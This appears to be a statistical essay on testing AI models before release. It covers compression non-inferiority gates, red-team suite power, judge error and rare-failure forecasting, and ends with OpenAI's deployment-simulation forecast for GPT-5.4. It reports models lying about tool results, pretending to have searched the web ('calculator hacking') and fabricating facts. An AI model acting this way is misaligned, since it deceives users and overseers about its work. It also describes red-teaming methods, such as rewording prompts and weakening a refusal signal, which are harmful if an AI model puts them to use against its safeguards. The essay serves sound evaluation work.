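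These figures assume no true difference between the models. If the compressed model is really 1 point worse and the margin is 2 points, the test has only a 1-point gap to detect. At 10% discordance, showing non-inferiority then takes about 6,180 prompts instead of 1,550. A developer who expects a small loss should plan the sample size for it or openly choose a wider margin.

A looser definition of "no loss" avoids this burden. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) calls compression "task-lossless" if it preserves benchmark accuracy within sampling variance. If this rule were used to approve replacements, a smaller sample would make it easier for a compressed model to pass, as it does with a difference test.

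### An audit of published claims

Singh also checked whether published claims that compression does no meaningful harm rested on enough data. The preregistered audit covered 17 claims from research papers, model cards and software vendors' documents, of which 16 met the rules for inclusion.

None of the 16 sources stated in advance how large a loss would count as negligible. None released the question-by-question results for the tasks behind its claim, so no outsider could run a paired test. Singh could not assess five of the claims, usually because the source left out basic information such as the sample size or the original model's score.

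Singh judged the other 11 against a 2-point margin, using discordance rates from similar public comparisons. Only the paper that introduced GPTQ, a widely used quantization method, fell short. It tested 1,838 questions, but Singh's formula required 2,010 at an assumed discordance of 13%. If the true discordance was below 11.9%, the sample was large enough.

With the corrected power calculation, ten of the eleven evaluations still have enough questions, and most have far more than they need. The exception is still GPTQ, whose requirement rises to about 2,780 questions. Its sample now falls short even at the lower quartile of Singh's discordance rates, where the requirement is about 1,890. The audit therefore gives little support to the idea that such claims typically rest on too small a sample, and missing margins and missing data are more common problems.

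A large enough sample does not prove a claim is true, and 16 sources chosen from three categories cannot represent the whole field. The individual comparisons in the public record are also much weaker than the pooled evaluations behind the claims. Among the newer releases, 78% of comparisons showed neither a significant difference nor equivalence within 2 points. Many covered a single subject with few questions.

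The audit also shows how loose wording can weaken a preregistration. Singh's protocol set a 2-point margin but allowed for a claim's own margin "when it states one". Singh first counted one underpowered claim, then five after treating the measured losses in the sources as margins. The count fell to four when one claim proved impossible to score. It returned to one when Singh stopped treating measured losses as margins, because none of the sources included a stated margin. The dated amendments let readers follow these changes, but the owner of a release gate would have faced the same ambiguity while a release was waiting.

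### What an unchanged average can hide

If compression makes a model fail 50 prompts it used to handle well and fixes 50 others, the behaviour rate stays the same. Such cancellation is common. In 145 of Singh's 1,707 comparisons, the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, but in 128 of those it got a different set of questions right. In the most extreme case, 34 of 198 questions went from right to wrong and another 34 from wrong to right.

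Updating a model to a new version has the same effect. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked four small models 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times each. Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5, but Cacioli classed it as reliably better on 15.3% of questions and reliably worse on 12.7%. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3. The main results list 21% of questions as reliably changed between the two Llama models, but other counts in the paper imply 30%, so the exact figure is uncertain.

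Cacioli's criterion comes from clinical psychology, where it identifies patients who have improved by more than measurement error. It divides the change in a question's success rate by a typical error for the whole benchmark. For Qwen, a change of two answers in ten met the criterion, although a question that a model answers correctly half the time often varies that much by chance. Most of the changes were far larger, and the median for Qwen was nine answers in ten.

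The study's check against chance can show that improvements outnumbered losses, but not that the losses were noise. The number of worsened Qwen questions, 254, was below the chance level of 299. But that level comes from randomly swapping the old and new labels for each whole question, which reverses a change without removing it.

Xu and Wu (*What Aggregate Scores Miss*, 2026) provide stronger evidence from larger models. They put 900 questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each, and counted a question as changed only if its success rate moved significantly and by at least 20 points. The average score rose in six of the nine comparisons (three pairs of models on three benchmarks), yet 4.4–8.3% of questions in those six became reliably worse. Shuffling the individual answers between models produced almost no false changes. They chose benchmarks on which the models were often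 inconsistent, so the share of questions that became worse would be lower on easier material.

A developer can estimate the overall behaviour rate from one answer per prompt, but needs repeated answers to identify the prompts that got worse. For the Llama pair, Cacioli found that single answers missed 42% of the questions that had reliably changed, and that a quarter of the questions they flagged had not reliably changed.

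Singh recommends reporting the discordance rate next to the change in the average, because it shows how much behaviour has changed. But Kübler and colleagues object to treating disagreements as damage, because rerunning the same model also produces them. One of their 8-bit models disagreed with its original on 8.7% of questions but showed no sign of lower accuracy.

Kübler and colleagues argue more convincingly that a release gate should not block a model on discordance alone. The developer still needs to guard against harm in one category that is offset in the average by gains in another, most directly by giving each important category of prompts its own test and margin. In Cacioli's study, Llama 3.1 got worse in physics but improved in law, economics and psychology. In a safety evaluation, better answers about fraud could likewise offset worse answers about self-harm.

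Compression adds its own variation. Quantization methods such as GPTQ and AWQ use a sample of text to decide how to round the model's numbers. Singh compared these two methods using five different samples each, and which one did better depended on the sample in five of eight comparisons. Developers should therefore run the release test on the exact compressed model they plan to release, since a result for another model made by the same method may not apply.

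### Gates with many measures

Testing each category separately makes an unchanged model more likely to fail by chance. With 20 independent difference tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With 20 independent non-inferiority tests at 80% power each, the chance of passing them all is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%.

The two kinds of gate need different corrections. For difference tests, the Bonferroni correction runs each of the 20 tests at the 0.25% level, which makes real harm harder to detect. With 10% discordance and 1,550 prompts, the chance of detecting a 2-point rise on one measure falls from 80% to about 37%. Raising it back to 80% takes about 3,330 prompts.

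Non-inferiority tests need no correction for multiple testing when the compressed model must pass all of them, as Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024) show in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, which sets out Spotify's rules for experiments. Suppose the compressed model is worse than the original by the full margin on one measure. It will pass that measure's test at most 5% of the time, and requiring it to pass other tests as well cannot raise its chance of release above 5%.

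Schultzberg and colleagues show that power needs correcting when a model must pass every test. For an unchanged model to pass 20 independent tests 80% of the time, each test needs about 98.9% power. At 10% discordance with a 2-point margin, this takes about 3,870 prompts per measure, compared with 1,550 for 80% power. If the measures rise and fall together, fewer prompts are enough, and the developer can estimate how many by simulating the full release decision with data from earlier models.

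This is a good reason to keep the list of required passes short. A developer can require a pass on the few behaviours where a failure would justify stopping a release, and use the remaining measures to decide what to investigate.

### Retesting and repeated looks

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that a test of a language model can pass in one run and fail in the next with no change to the system. Engineers often rerun failed evaluations, which is reasonable with ordinary software, but with a language model, a rerun gives a bad model another chance to pass by luck.

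A model that is worse than the original by exactly the margin has a 5% chance of passing a non-inferiority test at the 5% level. If the developer retests on fresh prompts until the model passes, that chance rises to 14% with up to three attempts and 40% with up to ten. Retesting is tempting because it also helps good models. If each test has 80% power, a model that performs as well as the original passes at least one of two attempts 96% of the time. A developer who wants to allow a second attempt can set both tests at the 2.5% level beforehand, or analyse the old and new data together using a rule that corrects for testing twice.

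*AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents, uses a deployment gate with three outcomes. A pass leads to deployment if the tests cover enough of the system, a failure blocks it, and an inconclusive result goes to a person for review. This reflects uncertainty better than forcing every result into a pass or a failure. However, if reviewers usually approve inconclusive results, the gate works like a difference test, and a smaller sample makes approval more likely. It is safer to respond to an inconclusive result by collecting more data under a rule fixed in advance.

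The rule has to account for how often the developer checks the results. With an ordinary non-inferiority test, checking after each fifth of the prompts and stopping at the first pass raises the chance of releasing a model that is worse than the original by exactly the margin from 5% to about 13%. *Sequential tests* allow repeated checks without this increase.

One approach uses *e-values*, which *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) explains for physicists. An e-value is a score that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the hypothesis being tested is true. In that case, the probability that it reaches 20 is at most 1/20. If the score is updated by multiplication as data arrive, the probability that it ever reaches 20 is still at most 1/20, however often anyone checks it.

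A non-inferiority gate with a 2-point margin can use a score that starts at 1. After each prompt, the developer multiplies it by

- 1.004 if both models get the same verdict;
- 0.804 if only the new model misbehaves;
- 1.204 if only the old model misbehaves.

These multipliers average 1 if the new model's true rate is 2 points higher, whatever the discordance rate, and less than 1 if it is more than 2 points higher. The developer releases the model if the score reaches 20, so a model at or beyond the 2-point margin has at most a 5% chance of being released.

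At 10% discordance, an unchanged model reaches 20 after about 1,550 prompts on average, almost the same as the fixed sample size needed for 80% power. A model that is 1 point better than the original needs only about 770. But some good models take much longer, so the developer must be prepared to use about 2,250 prompts to give an unchanged model an 80% chance of passing.

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) applies e-values to audits in which the evaluator chooses the next prompts after seeing earlier results. This could help testers search for categories in which a compressed model has become worse. Testing many categories still requires a correction, because e-values account for repeated looks at the data over time but not for the number of categories tested.

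The developer must also keep the whole record. Discarding a disappointing run and starting again from 1 is another way of retesting until the model passes, and the 5% guarantee then applies only to each run, not to the release decision.

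## Red-team suites that find no failures

Developers also test models with *red-team suites*, sets of prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. A well-trained model may refuse them all. The usual bell-curve interval doesn't work when there are no failures, but an exact calculation gives an upper limit on the true failure rate.

If the true failure rate is p and the prompts are independent, the probability of no failures in n prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean result has a probability of exactly 5%, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or

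upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a suite of 520 prompts finds no failures, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 0.57%. A model that fails on 5,700 of every million similar requests would still have a 5% chance of producing no failures in the suite.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the limit is close to 3/n, a shortcut called the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had reported series of operations without complications. By this rule, ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 300 clean prompts (299 by the exact formula), and ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives the exact figure for 0.1%, which is 2,995, for critical errors in reading financial documents.

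A suite can be large overall but have few questions about each kind of harm. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a suite of 313 forbidden questions in six categories, with at least 50 in each. If a model fails on none of them, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.95% for the whole suite but 5.8% for a category with 50 questions. A Bonferroni correction for the six categories raises that category's limit to 9.1%.

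### An audit of eight suites

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares the sizes of eight widely used suites with the sizes that safety claims require. Kaur assumed that one model fails on 1% of prompts and a safer one on 0.5%, then estimated each suite's power by simulation, with 8,000 random draws and a one-sided test at the 5% level. The table gives the published results and adds the upper limit from the formula above.

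| Suite | Prompts | What it tests | Power to detect a halving from 1% | Upper limit after no failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | Refusal of safe requests | 14.9% | 1.19% |
| HarmBench | 400 | Harmful requests | 18.7% | 0.75% |
| AdvBench | 520 | Harmful requests | 22.6% | 0.57% |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | Multiple-choice safety questions | 59.3% | 0.14% |

None of the eight suites reaches 80% power, which requires 3,679 prompts per model with a one-sided test and 4,670 with a two-sided test. The unpaired formula gives the same sample sizes. A release gate would more often be used to detect a doubling from 0.5% to 1%, which requires the same number of prompts.

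The suites detect changes in common failures more reliably. Half of them have at least 80% power to detect a drop in the failure rate from 8% to 4%. For a one-sided test, the unpaired formula requires about 430 prompts per model, so AdvBench is large enough and HarmBench is slightly too small. A two-sided test requires about 550, which is more than AdvBench has.

The audit uses only the number of prompts in each suite, so its results don't measure the suites' quality. Kaur acknowledges that the suites with the lowest and highest power don't try to elicit harmful answers. Among suites that do, the range of power is narrower and lower.

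The simulation also draws the two models' failures independently, although both models would normally answer the same prompts. If the safer model fails only where the other one also fails, McNemar's test reaches 80% power with about 1,350 prompts. If their failures are unrelated, pairing barely reduces the number of prompts needed. The requirement of 3,679 is therefore close to the worst case, and a developer can use earlier results on the same suite to work out how much lower its own requirement is.

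Kaur distinguishes comparing two models from bounding one model's failure rate, which is much easier. On AdvBench, a model with a 1% rate fails about five times and a model with a 0.5% rate two or three times, and chance alone often produces a gap of that size. But a model with a 1% rate has only a 0.5% chance of passing all 520 prompts. Seven of the eight suites have the 299 prompts needed to rule out a 1% rate, but none can reliably detect a drop from 1% to 0.5%. A developer can therefore truthfully report that a new model's rate is below 1% without knowing whether the model is safer than its predecessor.

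At lower failure rates, these suites will probably find no failures at all. A model that fails on 0.1% of prompts has a 73% chance of a clean result on StrongREJECT and a 59% chance on AdvBench. Kaur calls this the probability of "false certification", but passing the model is a mistake only if its failure rate exceeds the developer's limit. A developer who accepts any rate below 1% would be right to pass this model.

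Developers could publish the upper limit without collecting more data, since they already have the counts. In a preliminary review of nine public reports on frontier models, Kaur found only one result reported with exact numbers of both failures and trials.

### How far a clean result should shift the odds

The upper limit depends only on the number of clean prompts. Kaur also measures how much a clean result should change someone's mind, using a *likelihood ratio*. This compares how probable the result is at an unacceptable rate, p₁, and at an acceptable one, p₀:

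likelihood ratio = [(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]ⁿ.

The new odds that the model is unacceptable are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. A ratio near 1 barely changes the odds. Kaur sets the acceptable rate at half the unacceptable rate.

| Unacceptable rate | Ratio after 520 clean prompts | Clean prompts needed to halve the odds | Clean prompts needed to divide the odds by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 138 | 915 |
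| 0.1% | 0.77 | 1,386 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 13,862 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 0.997 | 138,629 | 921,028 |

The last column applies to a regulator who starts from even odds that the model is unsafe and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. That regulator should approve the release only once the odds have fallen to 1 in 100. The required number of clean prompts also depends on the acceptable rate. If that rate is 0.1% instead of 0.5%, only 77 clean prompts are needed to halve the odds, because 0.1% is easier to distinguish from 1%.

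Kaur uses 100,000 prompts as an illustrative limit on what a developer could feasibly run. If the unacceptable rate is below about 0.0014%, or 1 in 72,000, even 100,000 clean responses would not halve the odds. Kaur argues that for harms that may be this rare, developers should stop building larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

Kaur claims in the audit that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. With 520 prompts and an unacceptable rate of 1%, Kaur finds that the clean result provides 1.4 times as much evidence. But a model with a 1% rate would be expected to fail about five times, so a single failure is also evidence for the lower rate. One failure cuts the odds that the model has the unacceptable rate to about 15% of their earlier value, and no failures cuts them to 7%. A single failure raises these odds only if the unacceptable rate is below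 about 0.27%, and below 0.13% it is stronger evidence than a clean result. The claim therefore gives little reason to discount a failure when the concern is a rare harm.

The same measure applies to adaptive red-teaming, in which attackers change their approach in response to the model's answers. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it finds nothing, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were, about the same drop as from 4,400 clean prompts at a rate of 0.1%. If the campaign would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, finding nothing lowers the odds by only a third. A high success rate alone is therefore a poor measure of a campaign's value.

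To use this calculation, the developer must estimate both success rates, and estimating the first requires a reference model known to be unsafe. The whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts the attackers send, because each prompt depends on the answers before it.

### Related prompts, faulty judges and unusual questions

All these numbers are based on the assumptions that the prompts are independent and resemble what users will write, and that the scoring rule is fixed. Published suites depart from each assumption, and some departures matter more than others.

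Souly and colleagues found that 24 of AdvBench's 520 prompts ask for instructions for making a bomb. Counting these as a single prompt raises the upper limit on the failure rate only from 0.57% to 0.60%. Milder similarity across the whole suite would raise it more. If the prompts came in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the design effect would be 3.4, equivalent to about 150 independent prompts and a limit of roughly 1.9%. Kaur instead recommends a *beta-binomial* model, which lets the failure rate vary from group to group and gives a limit of about 1.2% for the same groups. With either method, an AdvBench run with no failures would no longer rule out a failure rate of 1%.

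Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2 shows why developers should also state what they are counting. In Kaur's account, Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had at least one response more harmful than a standard refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But the rate per response also matters, because users receive individual responses, and the report did not give the number of harmful ones. Each of the four prompts could have produced one to five, so the rate per response was between 0.2% and 1.2%.

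A judge that misses failures weakens a clean result. If it misses a fifth of them, zero flagged responses in 520 is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to 0.72%, and ruling out a rate of 1% takes 373 prompts with none flagged. Some judges are much worse. Souly and colleagues compared automated scores with human ratings of 1,361 responses, on a scale from 0 to 1. For responses that people rated at least partly harmful, the score from OpenAI's moderation tool was off by 0.76 on average, compared with 0.20 for the researchers' own judge. The moderation tool also scored responses too low overall, so a clean result from it would be very weak evidence.

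False alarms cause a different problem. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses, a model that never fails still has only a 0.2% chance of getting through 299 prompts without a flag. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, correct for this by moving the threshold. If the judge catches a share TPR of real failures and wrongly flags a share FPR of harmless responses, a true rate of α produces flags at the rate

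FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α.

If a judge catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses, a model with a true failure rate of 1% has an expected flag rate of 2.78%. To show that a model's failure rate is below 1%, the developer therefore has to show that its flag rate is below 2.78%, when even a perfect model would have a flag rate of 2%. Giving a perfect model an 80% chance of passing takes about 2,480 prompts, even if the developer knows the judge's error rates exactly.

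In practice, the developer has to estimate those rates from human-labelled responses. With 500 harmless responses, the estimated false-alarm rate has a standard error of 0.6 points, almost as large as the 0.78-point gap. Feng and colleagues account for this uncertainty in their threshold, but their main simulations use a failure limit of 25%, and they caution that the method's bell-curve approximations may be inaccurate for rare failures. For a suite of a few hundred prompts, it is simpler to have people check every flagged response, which leaves only the missed failures to correct for.

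The hardest assumption to defend is that the prompts represent real use. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that the suites' prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. But the queries came from ordinary use, and red-team suites are supposed to resemble attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

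Small changes in wording can also affect how often a model gives harmful answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used another model to reword 309 of the StrongREJECT questions in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models under test. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, rose from 0.02% to 45% with the worst rewording. This is the most extreme of 25 versions, so it exaggerates the typical effect. But attackers can also try many wordings, and a clean result on one wording is weak evidence about the others.

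### Acceptance plans that allow a failure

An *acceptance plan* specifies how many items to test (n) and how many failures to allow (c). Manufacturers use such plans to decide whether to accept a batch of goods, and NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* writes them as (n, c). For a model, passing either (299, 0) or (473, 1) rules out a failure rate of 1%, because a model with that rate would pass each plan just under 5% of the time.

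The probability of passing a plan that allows one failure is the chance of none plus the chance of exactly one:

(1 − p)ⁿ + n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹.

With a rate of 0.1% and 473 prompts, the two parts are 62.3% and 29.5%, so the model passes 91.8% of the time.

| True failure rate | No failures in 299 | At most one in 473 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 86% pass | 98% pass |
| 0.1% | 74% | 92% |
| 0.2% | 55% | 76% |
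| 0.5% | 22% | 32% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% |
| 2% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |

The zero-failure plan gives users no better protection at the limit than a plan that allows one failure, and it blocks more good models. It blocks 26% of models with a failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit. Allowing one failure reduces this to 8% but requires 174 more prompts. To have a 95% chance of passing, a model needs a failure rate of about 0.017% under the zero-failure plan and 0.075% under the one-failure plan.

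*Using Operating Characteristic (OC) Curves to Balance Cost and Risk* (Truett, 2013), a guide for US military testing, recommends choosing two failure rates before designing a test plan, one at which a system should usually pass and one at which it should usually be rejected. If the requirement is a single rate, planners may not notice how often the plan rejects good systems. In one of the guide's examples, the requirement is a failure rate of at most 10%, and the plan allows two failures in 50 trials. A system with a failure rate of 5%, half the limit, passes only 54% of the time. A developer who wants to block a language model that fails on 1% of prompts and pass one that fails on 0.1%, each at least 95% of the time, could allow two failures in 628 prompts. This plan passes the safer model 97% of the time.

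Allowing some failures makes sense only if they are roughly equal in severity. A developer may reasonably block a release over a single response that gives working instructions for a biological weapon, and apply an acceptance plan to less severe failures.

The developer also has to choose the plan before testing. If it starts with 299 prompts and, after one failure, adds 174 more and switches to the second plan, a model with a 1% failure rate passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Training the model to refuse the failed prompt and rerunning the same suite is worse, because the prompts are no longer a fresh sample, so the upper limit no longer applies.

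### Rates too low to sample directly

Sampling one response per prompt doesn't show how close each prompt came to producing a failure. Angell and colleagues gave five open models the 313 StrongREJECT questions. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the questions when it gave only its most likely answer. It gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it answered each question 10,000 times with ordinary randomness. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

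These figures are compatible with a low failure rate, since most of the 10,000 answers to a question may be harmless. But the figures still matter if an attacker can ask repeatedly, or if millions of people use the model. OpenAI's preregistered forecast of GPT-5.4's misbehaviour also raises the question of how common a misbehaviour must be before a test is likely to find it.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the most failure-prone prompts in an evaluation to predict how failure-prone the worst prompt in a much larger set would be. For each prompt, they estimate the probability of a failure, p, and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p). They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, relating each score to the logarithm of how rare a score that high is among the prompts. Extending the line gives the expected score of the worst prompt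 in the larger set.

For example, suppose the line gives a failure probability p of 1 in a million for the worst of 100 prompts and 1 in 10,000 for the worst of 1,000. Then −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, when the number of prompts rises tenfold. On the same line, it falls to 6.1 at 10,000 prompts, a failure probability of about 0.2%, and to 4.1 at 100,000 prompts, a probability of 1.7%. A developer who tested 1,000 prompts and saw no failures would therefore expect a set of 100,000 to contain a prompt that fails about once in 60 attempts.

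The main experiments concerned instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 substances, which matches Kaur's ceiling. Writing that many prompts is therefore feasible, though they are not necessarily independent. The researchers forecast results for 10,000 to 500,000 prompts from evaluations of 100 to 1,000, and compared the method with a simpler one that fits a log-normal distribution to all the prompts. The table gives the average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

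| Forecast | Method based on the ten highest scores | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability of the worst prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a set failure probability (from 1,000 prompts) | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one failure in the larger set (from 1,000 prompts) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. Since 72% of the forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten, a minority must have missed by much more. When predicting from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. The method underestimated the worst prompt's probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal method.

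Most of these tests used the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, which takes little compute to calculate but differs from the probability of any useful harmful answer. In a smaller experiment that repeatedly sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error for the worst prompt was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. That experiment covered substances for which some prompts already failed fairly often, and frequent failures are easier to predict.

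Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users' prompts differ in kind from the evaluation prompts. Their forecasts span at most three orders of magnitude, depend on only ten prompts, and have no uncertainty intervals. Such a forecast could not replace an upper limit in a release gate, because nothing guarantees that a model above the limit will fail the gate.

Estimating each prompt's failure probability by repeated sampling is expensive, and Jones and colleagues suggested *importance sampling* as a remedy. Angell and colleagues developed a version of it. They make an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more readily, sample from the copy, and correct for the alteration. For k sampled answers, the estimate is

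(1/k) × Σ h(x) × p(x)/q(x),

where h(x) is 1 if the judge considers answer x harmful and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the original model's probability of giving that answer, and q(x) is the copy's. If the copy is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure.

The researchers make the copy by weakening an internal signal associated with refusal. If they weaken it too much, the copy's answers become unlike the original model's and the corrections become erratic. They therefore blend the copy with the original, or let the original take over after the first few words. They use a tenth of the questions to find the best settings.

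The estimates generally agreed with those from direct sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers. About 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities near 0.01%. The method also worked for sycophancy and hallucination in two models, with 20 prompts for each behaviour. The reduction in answers was largest where failures were rare.

The evidence is weaker for the lowest rates. The reference values came from 10,000 direct samples, which would contain only one failure on average if the failure probability were 0.01%. A single failure in 10,000 is compatible with any probability from 0.0003% to 0.056%. The researchers also compared only questions with at least one failure in the direct samples. Some of their estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, which no feasible amount of direct sampling could check.

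The method requires access to the model's weights, so outside evaluators can seldom use it on commercial models. Errors by the judge also affect the estimate. If the original model has a kind of failure that the altered copy rarely produces, a limited sample will probably miss it, and the estimate will be too low.

Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to predict the worst failure probability among unseen prompts. Predictions from 30% of the reworded questions closely matched the results for the other 70%. But they split the rewordings at random, so both parts probably included rewordings of most of the original questions. That makes the task easier than predicting how a model will respond to new requests.

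High estimates are more useful than low ones because ordinary sampling can confirm them. For each of 100 questions, the researchers took the rewording with the highest estimate and sampled 100 answers from the unaltered model. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 61% of the reworded questions, compared with 11% of the originals.

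## OpenAI's preregistered forecast of GPT-5.4's misbehaviour

Few users write anything like the prompts in a red-team suite, so the results are little guide to how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tried to forecast that rate from real conversations. They registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026 and later compared them with the model's behaviour in ChatGPT. The forecasts failed their main preregistered test, but the team published them next to the actual rates, so readers can work out how far to trust such a forecast in a release decision.

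### How to simulate a deployment

*Deployment simulation* replays past conversations with a new model.

1. The researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The candidate model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
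4. A judge labels the replies for each tracked category. The share of replies it flags is the forecast, which the researchers freeze along with the judge's instructions.
5. After the release, the same judge labels the new model's real replies, and the researchers compare the two rates.

For GPT-5.4, the conversations came from GPT-5.2's deployment between 11 December and 31 January. There were about 200,000, so the simulation was probably about that size. The actual rates came from about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 between 12 and 26 March. The judge, GPT-5 Thinking, labelled 20 categories. Eleven covered disallowed content, such as hate or unsafe answers about self-harm, and nine mostly covered deceptive or evasive behaviour, such as inventing facts or lying about the results of tools.

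The forecasts apply only to ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They exclude business accounts, the API and conversations with attachments. The comparison tests only whether the simulation predicts the judge's labels. If the judge missed half of all cases both before and after the release, the forecast could match the measured rate exactly, though both would be half the true rate.

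Most of these behaviours are so rare that the simulation has to be large. By the unpaired formula, detecting a doubling from 10 to 20 cases per 100,000 replies takes about 185,000 replies per model, close to the number the team had. Detecting a doubling from 1 to 2 per 100,000 takes about 1.85 million replies per model. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

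### The hypotheses and the scoring rule

The team preregistered three hypotheses:

- H1: the simulation forecasts GPT-5.4's rates more accurately than assuming that every rate stays the same as GPT-5.2's.
- H2: it forecasts them more accurately than *Challenging Prompts*, OpenAI's set of difficult prompts from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved.
- H3: no new kind of misaligned behaviour occurs in GPT-5.4's ChatGPT traffic at a rate of about 0.003% or more.

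Challenging Prompts covers only nine of the 20 categories, and models fail its prompts far more often than they misbehave in ordinary use. Williams and colleagues therefore forecast GPT-5.4's rate of misbehaviour in ordinary use by fitting a straight line for each category, relating the logarithm of that rate to the logarithm of the failure rate on the prompts. Each line has two parameters and was fitted to only three earlier models.

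The scoring rule for H1 and H2 is the *negative log-likelihood*, which measures how surprising the actual result is under a forecast. If the judge flags K of N replies and the forecast rate was p, the score is

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N.

Lower scores are better, and the best possible forecast is the observed rate, K/N. In the category *calculator hacking*, the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. GPT-5.2 did this in 11.0 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2. Both forecasts were too low, but GPT-5.2's rate scores 0.0033, which is better than the simulation's 0.0039.

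The team used a *sign-flip test* to check whether the simulation forecasts better on average. If two forecasting methods are equally good, the difference between their scores in any category is as likely to favour one as the other. The test therefore reverses the signs of the differences in every possible combination, which gives 512 combinations for nine categories and about a million for 20. The p-value is the share of combinations in which the average favours the simulation at least as strongly as the observed average does. The sample size for this test is the number of categories, so collecting more conversations adds little power once the rates are measured precisely.

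### Registration, amendment and correction

The team registered its forecasts on 6 March and says it did so before the release. However, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) is dated 5 March, and the measurement window, which was to start seven days after the release, began on 12 March. Both dates suggest that the release was on 5 March. The discrepancy hardly matters, because the outcomes being forecast did not yet exist on 6 March.

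In the more important amendment, on 20 April, the team replaced all its forecasts after making the simulation more realistic, but kept the categories, hypotheses, scoring rule and tests. The measurement window had closed weeks earlier, but Williams and colleagues report that nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April. Outsiders can check the registration dates, but not when the team first saw the data.

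After seeing the outcomes, the team found a mistake in the code that turned Challenging Prompts scores into forecasts, and a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Both corrections made the simulation look worse by comparison, so there is little reason to suspect that the team made them to improve its results.

| Version | H1: simulation against GPT-5.2's rates | H2: simulation against Challenging Prompts |
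|---|---|---|
| 6 March forecasts | Better in 11 of 20 categories, p = 0.64 | Better in 7 of 9, p = 0.13 |
| 20 April forecasts, outcomes unseen | 12 of 20, p = 0.20 | 8 of 9, p = 0.006 |
| Corrected, outcomes seen | 11 of 20, p = 0.66 | 6 of 9, p = 0.047 |

### What the forecasts got right

No version of the analysis supported H1. In the corrected version, the simulation scored slightly worse on average than a forecast of no change.

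A few common behaviours decided this result, because the scoring rule gives them most of the weight. The simulation lost the most on fabricated facts, where it forecast 127 cases per 100,000. The actual rate was 322, much closer to GPT-5.2's 268. It gained almost as much on lying about tools, where it forecast 198 and the actual rate was 207, compared with 65 for GPT-5.2. Its gains and losses across the 11 categories of disallowed content nearly cancelled out. Someone responsible for a release gate might prefer other weights, since a forecast for extremist content that was 3.5 times too low barely affected the average.

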